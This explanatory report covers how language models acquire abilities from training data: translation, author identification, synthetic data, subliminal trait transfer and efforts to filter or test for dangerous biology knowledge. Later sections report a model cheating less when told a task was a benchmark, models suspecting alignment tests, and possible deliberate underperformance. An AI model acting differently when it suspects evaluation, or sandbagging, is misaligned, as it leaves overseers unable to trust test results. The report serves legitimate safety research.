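| Weights in model | Examples in prompt | All data | Passages with translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
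| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The removed text was 0.5% of the training data in this experiment, but it accounted for more than half of the smaller model's score without examples. The larger model depended on it much less, and still scored 17.3 without examples after the researchers removed almost everything that wasn't English. They suggest that it made better use of foreign text the detectors had missed and of similarities between languages that share the Latin alphabet. If that trend continues, developers of large models will find it hard to prevent a skill by deleting the text that obviously teaches it.

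### Removing every bilingual document

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (January 2026), Shao, Tang and colleagues separated bilingual text into kinds. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). They used a statistical filter to find documents that might mix the two languages, then a Llama model to check which ones did and sort them. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual.

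Of the bilingual documents, 14% were parallel, meaning they gave the same content in both languages. Many were dictionary pages, Airbnb listings or doctoral theses with two abstracts. Another 72% mixed languages without translating, like much of the text on forums and Pinterest. The remaining 14% combined unrelated texts.

| Training data | Average translation score (BLEU) | Correct answers when text and question are in different languages |
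|---|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 | 30.4% |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5% |
| No bilingual documents except parallel ones | 20.2 | 31.7% |
| No bilingual documents except mixed ones | 12.4 | 29.5% |

Parallel documents were therefore responsible for most of the translation skill, although they made up only about 0.3% of the corpus. In a sample of 1,000 translations, the English-German model trained without any bilingual documents wrote German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. When it didn't write German, it mostly repeated the English. When it did, it lost details, for example translating "his kids and his wife" as "his family and his wife".

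The models hardly needed bilingual documents to understand a second language. Without them, scores on reasoning and comprehension tests barely changed, and the question-answering scores in the table fell only slightly. The models apparently learned to connect the languages from separate texts in each. An auditor who deleted every bilingual page would have removed much of the ability to translate but left the ability to understand. Understanding matters more to a government worried about someone asking for a recipe in another language.

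### Explaining a skill and predicting it

These experiments explain, after the fact, much of the models' ability to translate. They don't fully explain GPT-2's French, because the examples that Radford and colleagues found were mostly French phrases quoted in English prose. Shao and colleagues would probably have classed documents containing these as mixed, and mixed documents helped their models only a little.

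Radford and colleagues had expected a large enough model to learn tasks that its training text happened to demonstrate, so they tested translation. The French result surprised them because they thought they had removed the French text. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed translation among the likely uses of such systems and warned of malicious uses "we can't yet anticipate".

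A developer can also roughly estimate how many French translations a corpus happens to include by counting its ordinary French pages. Across the 44 languages in PaLM's data, the number of passages in a language correlated strongly (0.94) with the number containing translations between that language and English.

How well a model translates depends on where translations appear in its training data, not only on how many there are. For *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion weights and varied the placement of translated sentences. From English into Indonesian, the model scored 22 BLEU when each translation came directly after its original, and 2 when the researchers shuffled the English sentences to separate them from their translations. Putting all the pairs at the start of training gave 7, and putting them at the end gave 36. Models that had learned to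 translate in only one direction could not translate in the other, which resembles the reversal curse.

Tests during training can mislead too. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model on nine languages without deliberately adding any translations. They saved a version every 185 million tokens and asked each one to translate single words. Early versions often repeated a word from the prompt, which is sometimes correct, since "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. The model began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens of training. Someone who stopped testing at 10 billion could have concluded that it had only learned to copy.

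A developer who has translation in mind can predict that a web-trained model will translate, and roughly which languages it will handle best. Predicting its translation scores would take a training experiment. For a skill that nobody has named, the developer wouldn't know what to count in the training data.

### Languages claimed and languages used

Developers could ask a finished model to list the languages it can use. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos tried this with five leading models in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (May 2026), wording the question in 20 ways. After each answer, they had the model write a sentence in every language it had listed and checked the results with a language detector. They also tested longer writing in 141 languages. The last column covers the 14 of these with the fewest digital resources.

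| Model | Languages claimed at least once | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed all 20 times | Long texts in the right language, 14 hardest languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 | 89.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 | 76.5% |

The lists were a poor guide to what the models could do. Gemini listed the fewest languages but was the most likely to stay in the right language when writing in the hardest ones. English was Llama's only stable language mainly because its lists varied so much, from one language to 183. The detector labeled only 81% of reference samples exactly as expected, partly because it divided some dialects differently, so some of the unconfirmed languages may have been genuine.

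A model can write in the right language and still write badly. The ranking of the five models depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was the best translator, and Claude was the best at writing working programs from instructions in many languages. The story and translation prompts allowed the models to decline, but the models usually attempted the task even when they did it badly.

Models also responded that they did not know languages they could partly use. Llama responded that it could not "write or speak" Welsh, then correctly translated a Welsh question as "Do you live here?" Claude did much the same with Acehnese, a language of Indonesia. Translating into English requires only understanding the other language, so these answers don't strictly contradict the translations. But an inventory based on the models' own answers would have left out that understanding.

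### Questions about 2,660 languages

Unplanned learning also leaves large gaps. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned an atlas of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions about 192 features, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, above the 23.4% expected from random guessing but below the 53.9% expected from always choosing the most common answer worldwide.

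Among 100 languages with especially full records, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 70% for Hebrew to 25% for Maricopa, a Native American language. As with individual facts, it did better on languages with more text to learn from. The two other models tested, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, did worse overall. All three models are now old, and newer ones may have filled some of the gaps. The test measures knowledge *about* a language, which many fluent speakers lack. Still, a developer who saw GPT-4o describe English grammar correctly could not have assumed it knew the grammar of most other languages.

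### Skills found in finished models

In 2023, Briakou and colleagues found that PaLM, a language model Google had described in 2022, could translate much better than earlier tests had suggested. Researchers usually prompted such models with the English names of the languages, such as "French:". Briakou and colleagues noticed that many translations in PaLM's training data had labels in the language itself, such as "Français:", and the model translated better when they used these labels as prompts.

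Reading the training data showed researchers which labels to use in translation prompts. When the prompts contained no examples, the new labels raised PaLM's average score for translating out of English from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure that compares sequences of characters. The score rose mainly because the model wrote in the requested language 97% of the time, up from 69%. The labels made no difference when the prompt included five examples, so a tester who always gave examples would have seen the skill from the start.

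A more worrying skill is naming the author of an unsigned text. In October 2025, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues argued in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* that researchers had made too little use of what language models learn about style in pretraining. Their method used the probabilities that a model assigns to a text and worked better with larger models.

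By November 2026, a model could often name a text's author when simply asked. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The study appeared in the same month as Anthropic's risk assessment of the underlying model, but the 2025 work suggests earlier models already had some of the skill.

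The conference reviews had never been public, so a search of the web data would probably not have found them. The model must have connected their style or content with the reviewers' published writing. So a hospital that removes names from patients' written complaints before sharing them could still expose patients who write a lot online.

Desai and colleagues found that the model's accuracy at recognizing a person's writing depended on how much of that writing was in its pretraining data and how much reasoning it did. The model's answer when asked how familiar it was with someone also predicted whether it could recognize their writing. A developer could have asked the same question before release to estimate whom the model might expose.

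## Can knowledge be traced through synthetic data and distillation?

Radford and colleagues could look for the source of GPT-2's French because people had written the French text it learned from, and that text was still in the corpus. If a model wrote part of the training text, tracing knowledge from that part requires examining that model's own training, which another company may have done.

### How model-written text gets into training

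Most of the synthetic data in the largest disclosed amounts is rephrased web text. A developer has a model rewrite a web page, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe more than 8 trillion generated tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion multilingual text and 0.8 trillion code. The full training mix had 20 trillion tokens, so models wrote about 40% of the mix if all the generated text was included. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens from rephrasing Common Crawl pages of medium-high quality.

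Models also write textbooks and exercises from scratch. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes 191 billion tokens of science and mathematics teaching material in 19 fields. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus made entirely of such text.

In distillation, the student often trains on a teacher's answers. *MedPsy* (2026) generated about 10 million training examples for a small medical model and had one teacher, Baichuan-M3-235B, write every long answer. A student can also train on the teacher's probabilities. The student writes a text, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

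Some model-written text gets into training data by accident, because people post chatbots' answers online and crawlers collect them. Few of these pages are labeled as model-written. Microsoft AI tried to remove them from its web data, but nobody can easily check how many pages a filter like this misses.

Knowledge can also pass between models through their weights, without any text. Yandex built an earlier version of its Alice model by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, so that version began with whatever Qwen3 had learned. Yandex trained *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) from random weights instead, on 17.5 trillion tokens.

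Test scores may not reveal which kind of text a model trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on 10 billion tokens of real web pages and the other on model-written questions and answers based on the same collection. The first had an average score of 44.0% and the second 44.1%.

### One fact, from a web page to a student

Suppose a page on a local history site states that the lighthouse in the (invented) village of Askvik opened in 1871. A developer trains a teacher model on the page and on a rephrased version of it. Another developer asks the teacher for an essay on lighthouses. The essay mentions Askvik and the date, and the second developer trains a student model on it.

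| Record | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Student's corpus | The essay, with the date | The original page |
| Teacher's corpus | The page and its rephrased version | Whether the teacher learned the date or passed it on |
| Attribution score for the student's answer | That the essay probably taught the student the date | Everything before the essay |
| Log of generated text | Which teacher wrote the essay, when, and from what prompt | Where the teacher got the date |

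Influence functions score only the student's own training data, so they can attribute an output to an essay the teacher wrote but not to the data the teacher learned from. That would take a second calculation on the teacher, with access to its weights and training data.

Rephrasing can also add facts. The rephrasing model might write that the lighthouse opened "in 1871, the year Germany became an empire", although the page never mentions Germany. *BeyondWeb* (2025) rephrased 10 billion tokens of web text and counted the result as containing no more knowledge from the internet than the original. That assumption is reasonable for comparing training methods but risky for an inventory, because the rephrasing model has learned from far more than those 10 billion tokens.

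Training a student model on its teacher's probabilities leaves even less evidence. The student might write "The Askvik lighthouse opened in 1850", while the teacher gives 1871 a much higher probability than 1850. The student can then learn the right date from text that states the wrong one. If the developer saved only the text, a search for 1871 would find nothing.

### Owls in the numbers

A teacher can also pass on something that nobody would recognize in its text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment. It had four steps:

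1. Researchers gave a model a standing instruction to love owls. This made it the teacher.
2. They had it continue lists of random numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Software discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and asked it for its favourite animal.

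The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Students trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction served as a control. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. When they trained a teacher to misbehave broadly, its students misbehaved too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

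Neither people nor simple software can find the preference in the lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish lists written by a teacher model told to love pandas from ordinary ones, but it did hardly better than chance.

### Why the starting weights matter

The theoretical explanation concerns a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. Let **Δ** be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the unrelated task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J**Δ**. If training minimizes the squared difference, one step of size η moves the student's weights by

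step = η Jᵀ J **Δ**

overlap with the teacher's change = **Δ** · step = η |J**Δ**|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher on this first step. It moves towards the teacher unless the trait has no effect on the unrelated outputs.

Suppose a model outputs the sum of its two weights, and the first weight also controls its preference for owls. A teacher made by raising the first weight by 1 outputs a number that is 1 higher. If a student starts from the original weights and is trained to match that number, both of its weights rise, because both affect the sum, and its preference for owls increases. In a student that starts from different weights, the weights that affect numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

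*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this proof holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps go the same way. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the later steps on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, was trained only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It could then read 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that also helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the meaningless outputs just as well.

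This toy network passed on a skill, but the experiments with language models mostly concern preferences. They don't show that a model could pass on a fact such as a patient's address through a list of numbers.

### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result on open models and found that the effect varies greatly. After a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the share of its answers naming him rose from 0.06% to about 78%. For some animals, the same method lowered the share, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect.

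The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appeared only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also usually disappeared if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing.

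In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model called Pythia, so LoRA isn't necessary. The effect also appeared when teacher and student had different starting points, but it was much weaker. The table gives their results for number lists. The control student was trained on lists from a model without the preference.

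| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this happened because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities, and the student was trained on those probabilities even though no animal appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, the effect fell sharply.

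In the result most relevant to web-scale training, Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it faithfully paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and trained another copy (the student) on the paraphrases. The student chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on neutral paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the rise was 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. Teacher and student were also the same model, so the result may apply less to a developer who rephrases trillions of tokens with somebody else's model.

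### Working back from the data

Influence scores can sometimes identify the training examples responsible for a learned preference. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, trained a Qwen student on only the 30% of number lists that scored highest for a preference for dogs, and the student picked up the full preference. The scores separated the lists less well for elephants. On Olmo 3, scores for whole lists were nearly useless except for dogs. An auditor would also have to suspect a preference for dogs before calculating the scores.

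*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Nathan Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) avoids that problem by reconstructing the teacher's instruction. The method searches for an artificial prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that makes the model as likely as possible to produce the dataset. It then asks the model to put that prompt into words. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. In these tests the researchers had the model that produced the data, but an outside auditor often won't have that model.

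A developer who had saved the instruction could have looked it up, but a saved instruction wouldn't reveal a trait that came from the teacher's own training. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference.

### Better records than the web has

The maker of generated text can record exactly where it came from, which is a great advantage over web text, since nobody knows who wrote most web pages. NVIDIA, for example, has released its dataset of rephrased pages and reports that it made them with Qwen3-30B-A3B, using five prompts and originals from 110 Common Crawl snapshots.

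The source material can also be small. According to *It's All Training*, a "viable" training environment needs only 50,000 Wikipedia articles as a starting point. If each is 1,000 words long, one person could read them all in under two years of full-time work, but still wouldn't know what the generating model had added.

Distillation can also fail to transfer knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suppressed unwanted knowledge in a teacher model, then trained a student model with random starting weights to match the teacher's probabilities. The student was much harder to retrain in the unwanted knowledge than the teacher was. A likely reason is that a student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that the teacher holds but no longer expresses. The results varied with the suppression method, and resistance to retraining doesn't prove that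 none of the unwanted knowledge transferred.

To keep the chain intact, a developer would need to save:

- the source document, exact model version, prompt, settings and date for each generated text
- the teacher's version and the texts it scored, if the student trained on probabilities
- the origin of both models' starting weights
- the same records for the teacher, and for any model that taught the teacher

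The first of these takes little storage. If Trinity Large's 8 trillion generated tokens came in 500-token documents, there would be 16 billion documents. At 100 bytes per entry, the log would take up 1.6 terabytes, about a twentieth as much as the text.

Some information about where synthetic data came from is kept when the data is reused. *EngGPT2* (2026) names Qwen3 and DeepSeek models as the source of a dataset it reused from NVIDIA, and notes that their licence terms apply to any distributed model trained on the data. Other details are lost. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes the token counts for its mix, which includes NVIDIA's synthetic text, as close approximations and not "an exact token ledger".

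None of these developers publishes the whole chain. NVIDIA's record is among the most detailed, but it leads back to Qwen3, whose weights Alibaba has released without the training data. The Allen Institute publishes the data for Olmo 3, including the synthetic part, but some of that text came from Gemini, whose training data Google keeps private.

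## Can anyone show that a dangerous ability is absent?

A developer who can't identify everything a model has learned may still be able to show that it lacks one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have tried to show this either by keeping the subject out of the training data or by testing the finished model as hard as possible and failing to find the ability.

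### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about risky biology. Their proxy for dangerous knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on virology and laboratory techniques that have some bearing on biological weapons but are harmless in themselves.

A Llama model first picked out technical terms from thousands of papers on these subjects. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version deleted all the flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the ones that looked harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used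 for training.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list and classifier |
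|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, options visible | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Risky biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly affected the general scores, and in the second format it lowered the biology score to about the level of guessing. With the options visible, the biology score stayed around 35%, either because the models could still use clues in the options or because some of the knowledge had got through the filter. The researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the original test, so filtering couldn't have lowered the score very much.

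The main advantage of filtering was that it made the removed knowledge harder to put back. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the removed subjects, going through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

To build such a filter, a developer has to name a subject and collect examples of it, but doesn't need to list everything else in the corpus or the model. Filtering is therefore far more practical than an inventory, but like a capability threshold, it covers only dangers that somebody has named.

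A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary with the answer. So a model with web search could look up much of what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is a good reply for single facts, but a model might still help a beginner understand and combine ten difficult papers.

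### Cutting words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is crude. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a filter has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford tested a finer method on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their stand-in for a dangerous subject was medicine, and they wanted the models to stay good at biology. A classifier marked individual medical tokens, and software replaced each with a blank that the model never had to predict. They measured the effect as

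slowdown = (computing power used to train the filtered model) / (computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold when the filter deleted whole documents and more than 7,000-fold when it removed tokens. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

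The study's models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computing power, so the figure of 7,000 appears to depend on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any the researchers trained. A model that learns a subject more slowly can also still learn it if trained with enough computing power. By a rough count, Microsoft's model used 16,000 times as much computing power as the study's largest model. If token filtering slowed its learning of medicine 7,000-fold, it would still predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with twice the computing power of the study's largest. The slowdown might be greater in a model of that size, because filtering worked better as the study's models grew.

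### One novel's worth of medical papers

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took for models with about a billion weights.

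| Safeguard | Tokens needed | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 76,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 110,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 170,000 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 1.6 million |

Restoring the lost knowledge took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone, but even the larger amount, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

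These amounts are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. 76,000 words is about the length of a novel, far too short to teach someone medicine. The filtered models may have picked up most of what they needed from the remaining text, or perhaps predicting medical papers is partly about learning their style and vocabulary. One result favours the second explanation. After the suppressed model caught up at predicting papers, it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which may be one reason their models withstood so much more training.

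In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also got a mixed result with open-weight models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. Filtering the data was effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### Harmful abilities from harmless data

Even if a filter removed every document on a given subject, a model might still work the subject out from the remaining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data.

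A model may be able to infer knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Models have identified hidden cities from scattered distances, and PSI's system found a proof that nobody had published. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text contributes to an ability without containing any knowledge of the subject, so a classifier trained to spot the subject will miss it. But their filtered models were trained on plenty of biology and still scored close to guessing on medical exams. Those models were small, and a larger one might be better at inferring the missing knowledge.

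Filtering has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but they cite failures with narrower scientific topics and an ineffective attempt on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones. Attacking a computer system, for example, takes much of the same knowledge as defending it.

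A developer could study the problem safely by removing a harmless technical subject, such as clockmaking, from a large model's training data. Testers could then see how much of the subject the model can reconstruct from physics and engineering.

### What a failed test establishes

The second approach is to test the finished model, which doesn't require access to the training data. But a model may fail a test because it refused, misunderstood the prompt or ran out of time, even if it has the ability. A tester who finds nothing can therefore report only that the model didn't show the ability with the prompts, tools and time it was given.

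Luck matters too, even with a good prompt. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem in one attempt out of 1,000. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

so the tester will probably see nothing. Somebody who later makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, although they would still have to recognize the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

### Retraining as a stronger test

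Fine-tuning a model on the task removes several of these difficulties. The tester collects examples with correct solutions, trains the model on some of them and tests it on the rest. Training adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely, so the tester no longer has to find the right wording or get past a refusal. If the model does well after training on only a handful of examples, it almost certainly had most of the ability already.

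Researchers can test methods for finding hidden abilities by suppressing an ability on purpose and then trying to recover it. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments of this kind that fine-tuning on a few examples is particularly effective. The best defences had resisted fine-tuning on only dozens or hundreds of examples. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, fine-tuning recovered the ability in all eight cases where they had used unlearning or suppression, at four model sizes each.

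How an ability returns can also indicate whether it was ever gone. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. At first this worked about as well as filtering. When they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the safeguard quickly stopped working. Those articles are unlikely to have taught the model much specialized virology, so it had probably kept the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't improve after the same training.

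Rathi and Radford found a similar contrast. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as much medical text as one that had undergone unlearning. The unlearned model's predictions improved almost immediately, while the filtered models' predictions improved gradually.

Recovery rates allow a tester to put a number on a failure. Suppose the tester thinks an ability is as likely to be present as absent, and the method finds it 90% of the time when it is there. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the ability is

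(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If the method finds it only half the time, the answer is 33%. The calculation assumes that the ability the tester is worried about is as easy to find as the ones researchers hide. It might be harder to find if the model learned to conceal it without anyone planning that.

Retraining can teach a model something new, so success after retraining doesn't prove that the model had the ability before. It can also raise a test score without teaching the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

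The method also needs correct examples. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous examples to be much harder to obtain. No examples exist for a nerve agent that nobody has invented. A better retraining method might also succeed where the tester's failed, so O'Brien and colleagues describe their own attacks as giving "only" a lower bound on the worst case.

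### A model that suspects a test

Test results are useful only if the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

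This doesn't mean that the model hid an ability. A model can consider that it might be in a test and dismiss the idea, or suspect a test and carry on as before. It may also suspect a test just as often during ordinary work, in which case the suspicion isn't evidence that it can tell the two apart. The figure also comes from a test of conduct, and in a test of skill, a model that suspects someone is grading it might try harder.

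A tester can check whether the suspicion affects results by comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. This is harder if the model doesn't suspect a test in only 4% of runs, because there are few of them to compare and they may be unusual in other ways.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of a test can influence what these models do. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the tested model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

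In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

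Fable 5.2 had the same weights in both conditions, so it had the same ability in both but used it at different rates. If a model did this with a dangerous skill, testers could badly underestimate that skill. Fine-tuning on correct solutions is a partial remedy because it changes the weights whether or not the model infers that it is being tested. Reinforcement learning is a weaker remedy because it can reward only the attempts a model makes.

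### How much a developer can claim

The two approaches support claims of different strength, and each claim needs its conditions attached.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | The model had little direct exposure to the named subject | Documents the filter missed, or an ability built from other material |
| Failed prompts | These testers didn't bring the ability out with these tools and this much time | A better prompt, more attempts, or deliberate underperformance |
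| Failed retraining | Retraining of a stated kind and size didn't produce the ability | Better examples, more training, or a different method |
| Filtered data and failed retraining | The model probably lacks the knowledge, and restoring it would take substantial effort | Any of the above, or the same information supplied in a prompt |

Developers' wording reflects these limits. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims only that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

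The combination in the last row is the strongest, because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A filter can miss documents without anyone noticing, but retraining should then bring the knowledge back faster than it would if the model had never learned it. For a government, the result is best expressed as the amount of text, expertise and computing power somebody would need to give the model the ability. If that is more than they would need to do the same thing without the model, the model adds little to the danger.

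A hospital that wants to know whether a model has learned its patients' details can hope for a firmer answer. A model might work out a chemical reaction from general principles, but it can learn a patient's phone number only from text that contains or hints at it. If a developer removed every document that mentioned the hospital's patients, and retraining the model on similar records didn't make it any better at supplying those patients' details, the hospital would have good reason to believe that the model had never learned them. The hospital would first have to give the developer a list of its patients, or persuade the developer to let the hospital's own software search the data.
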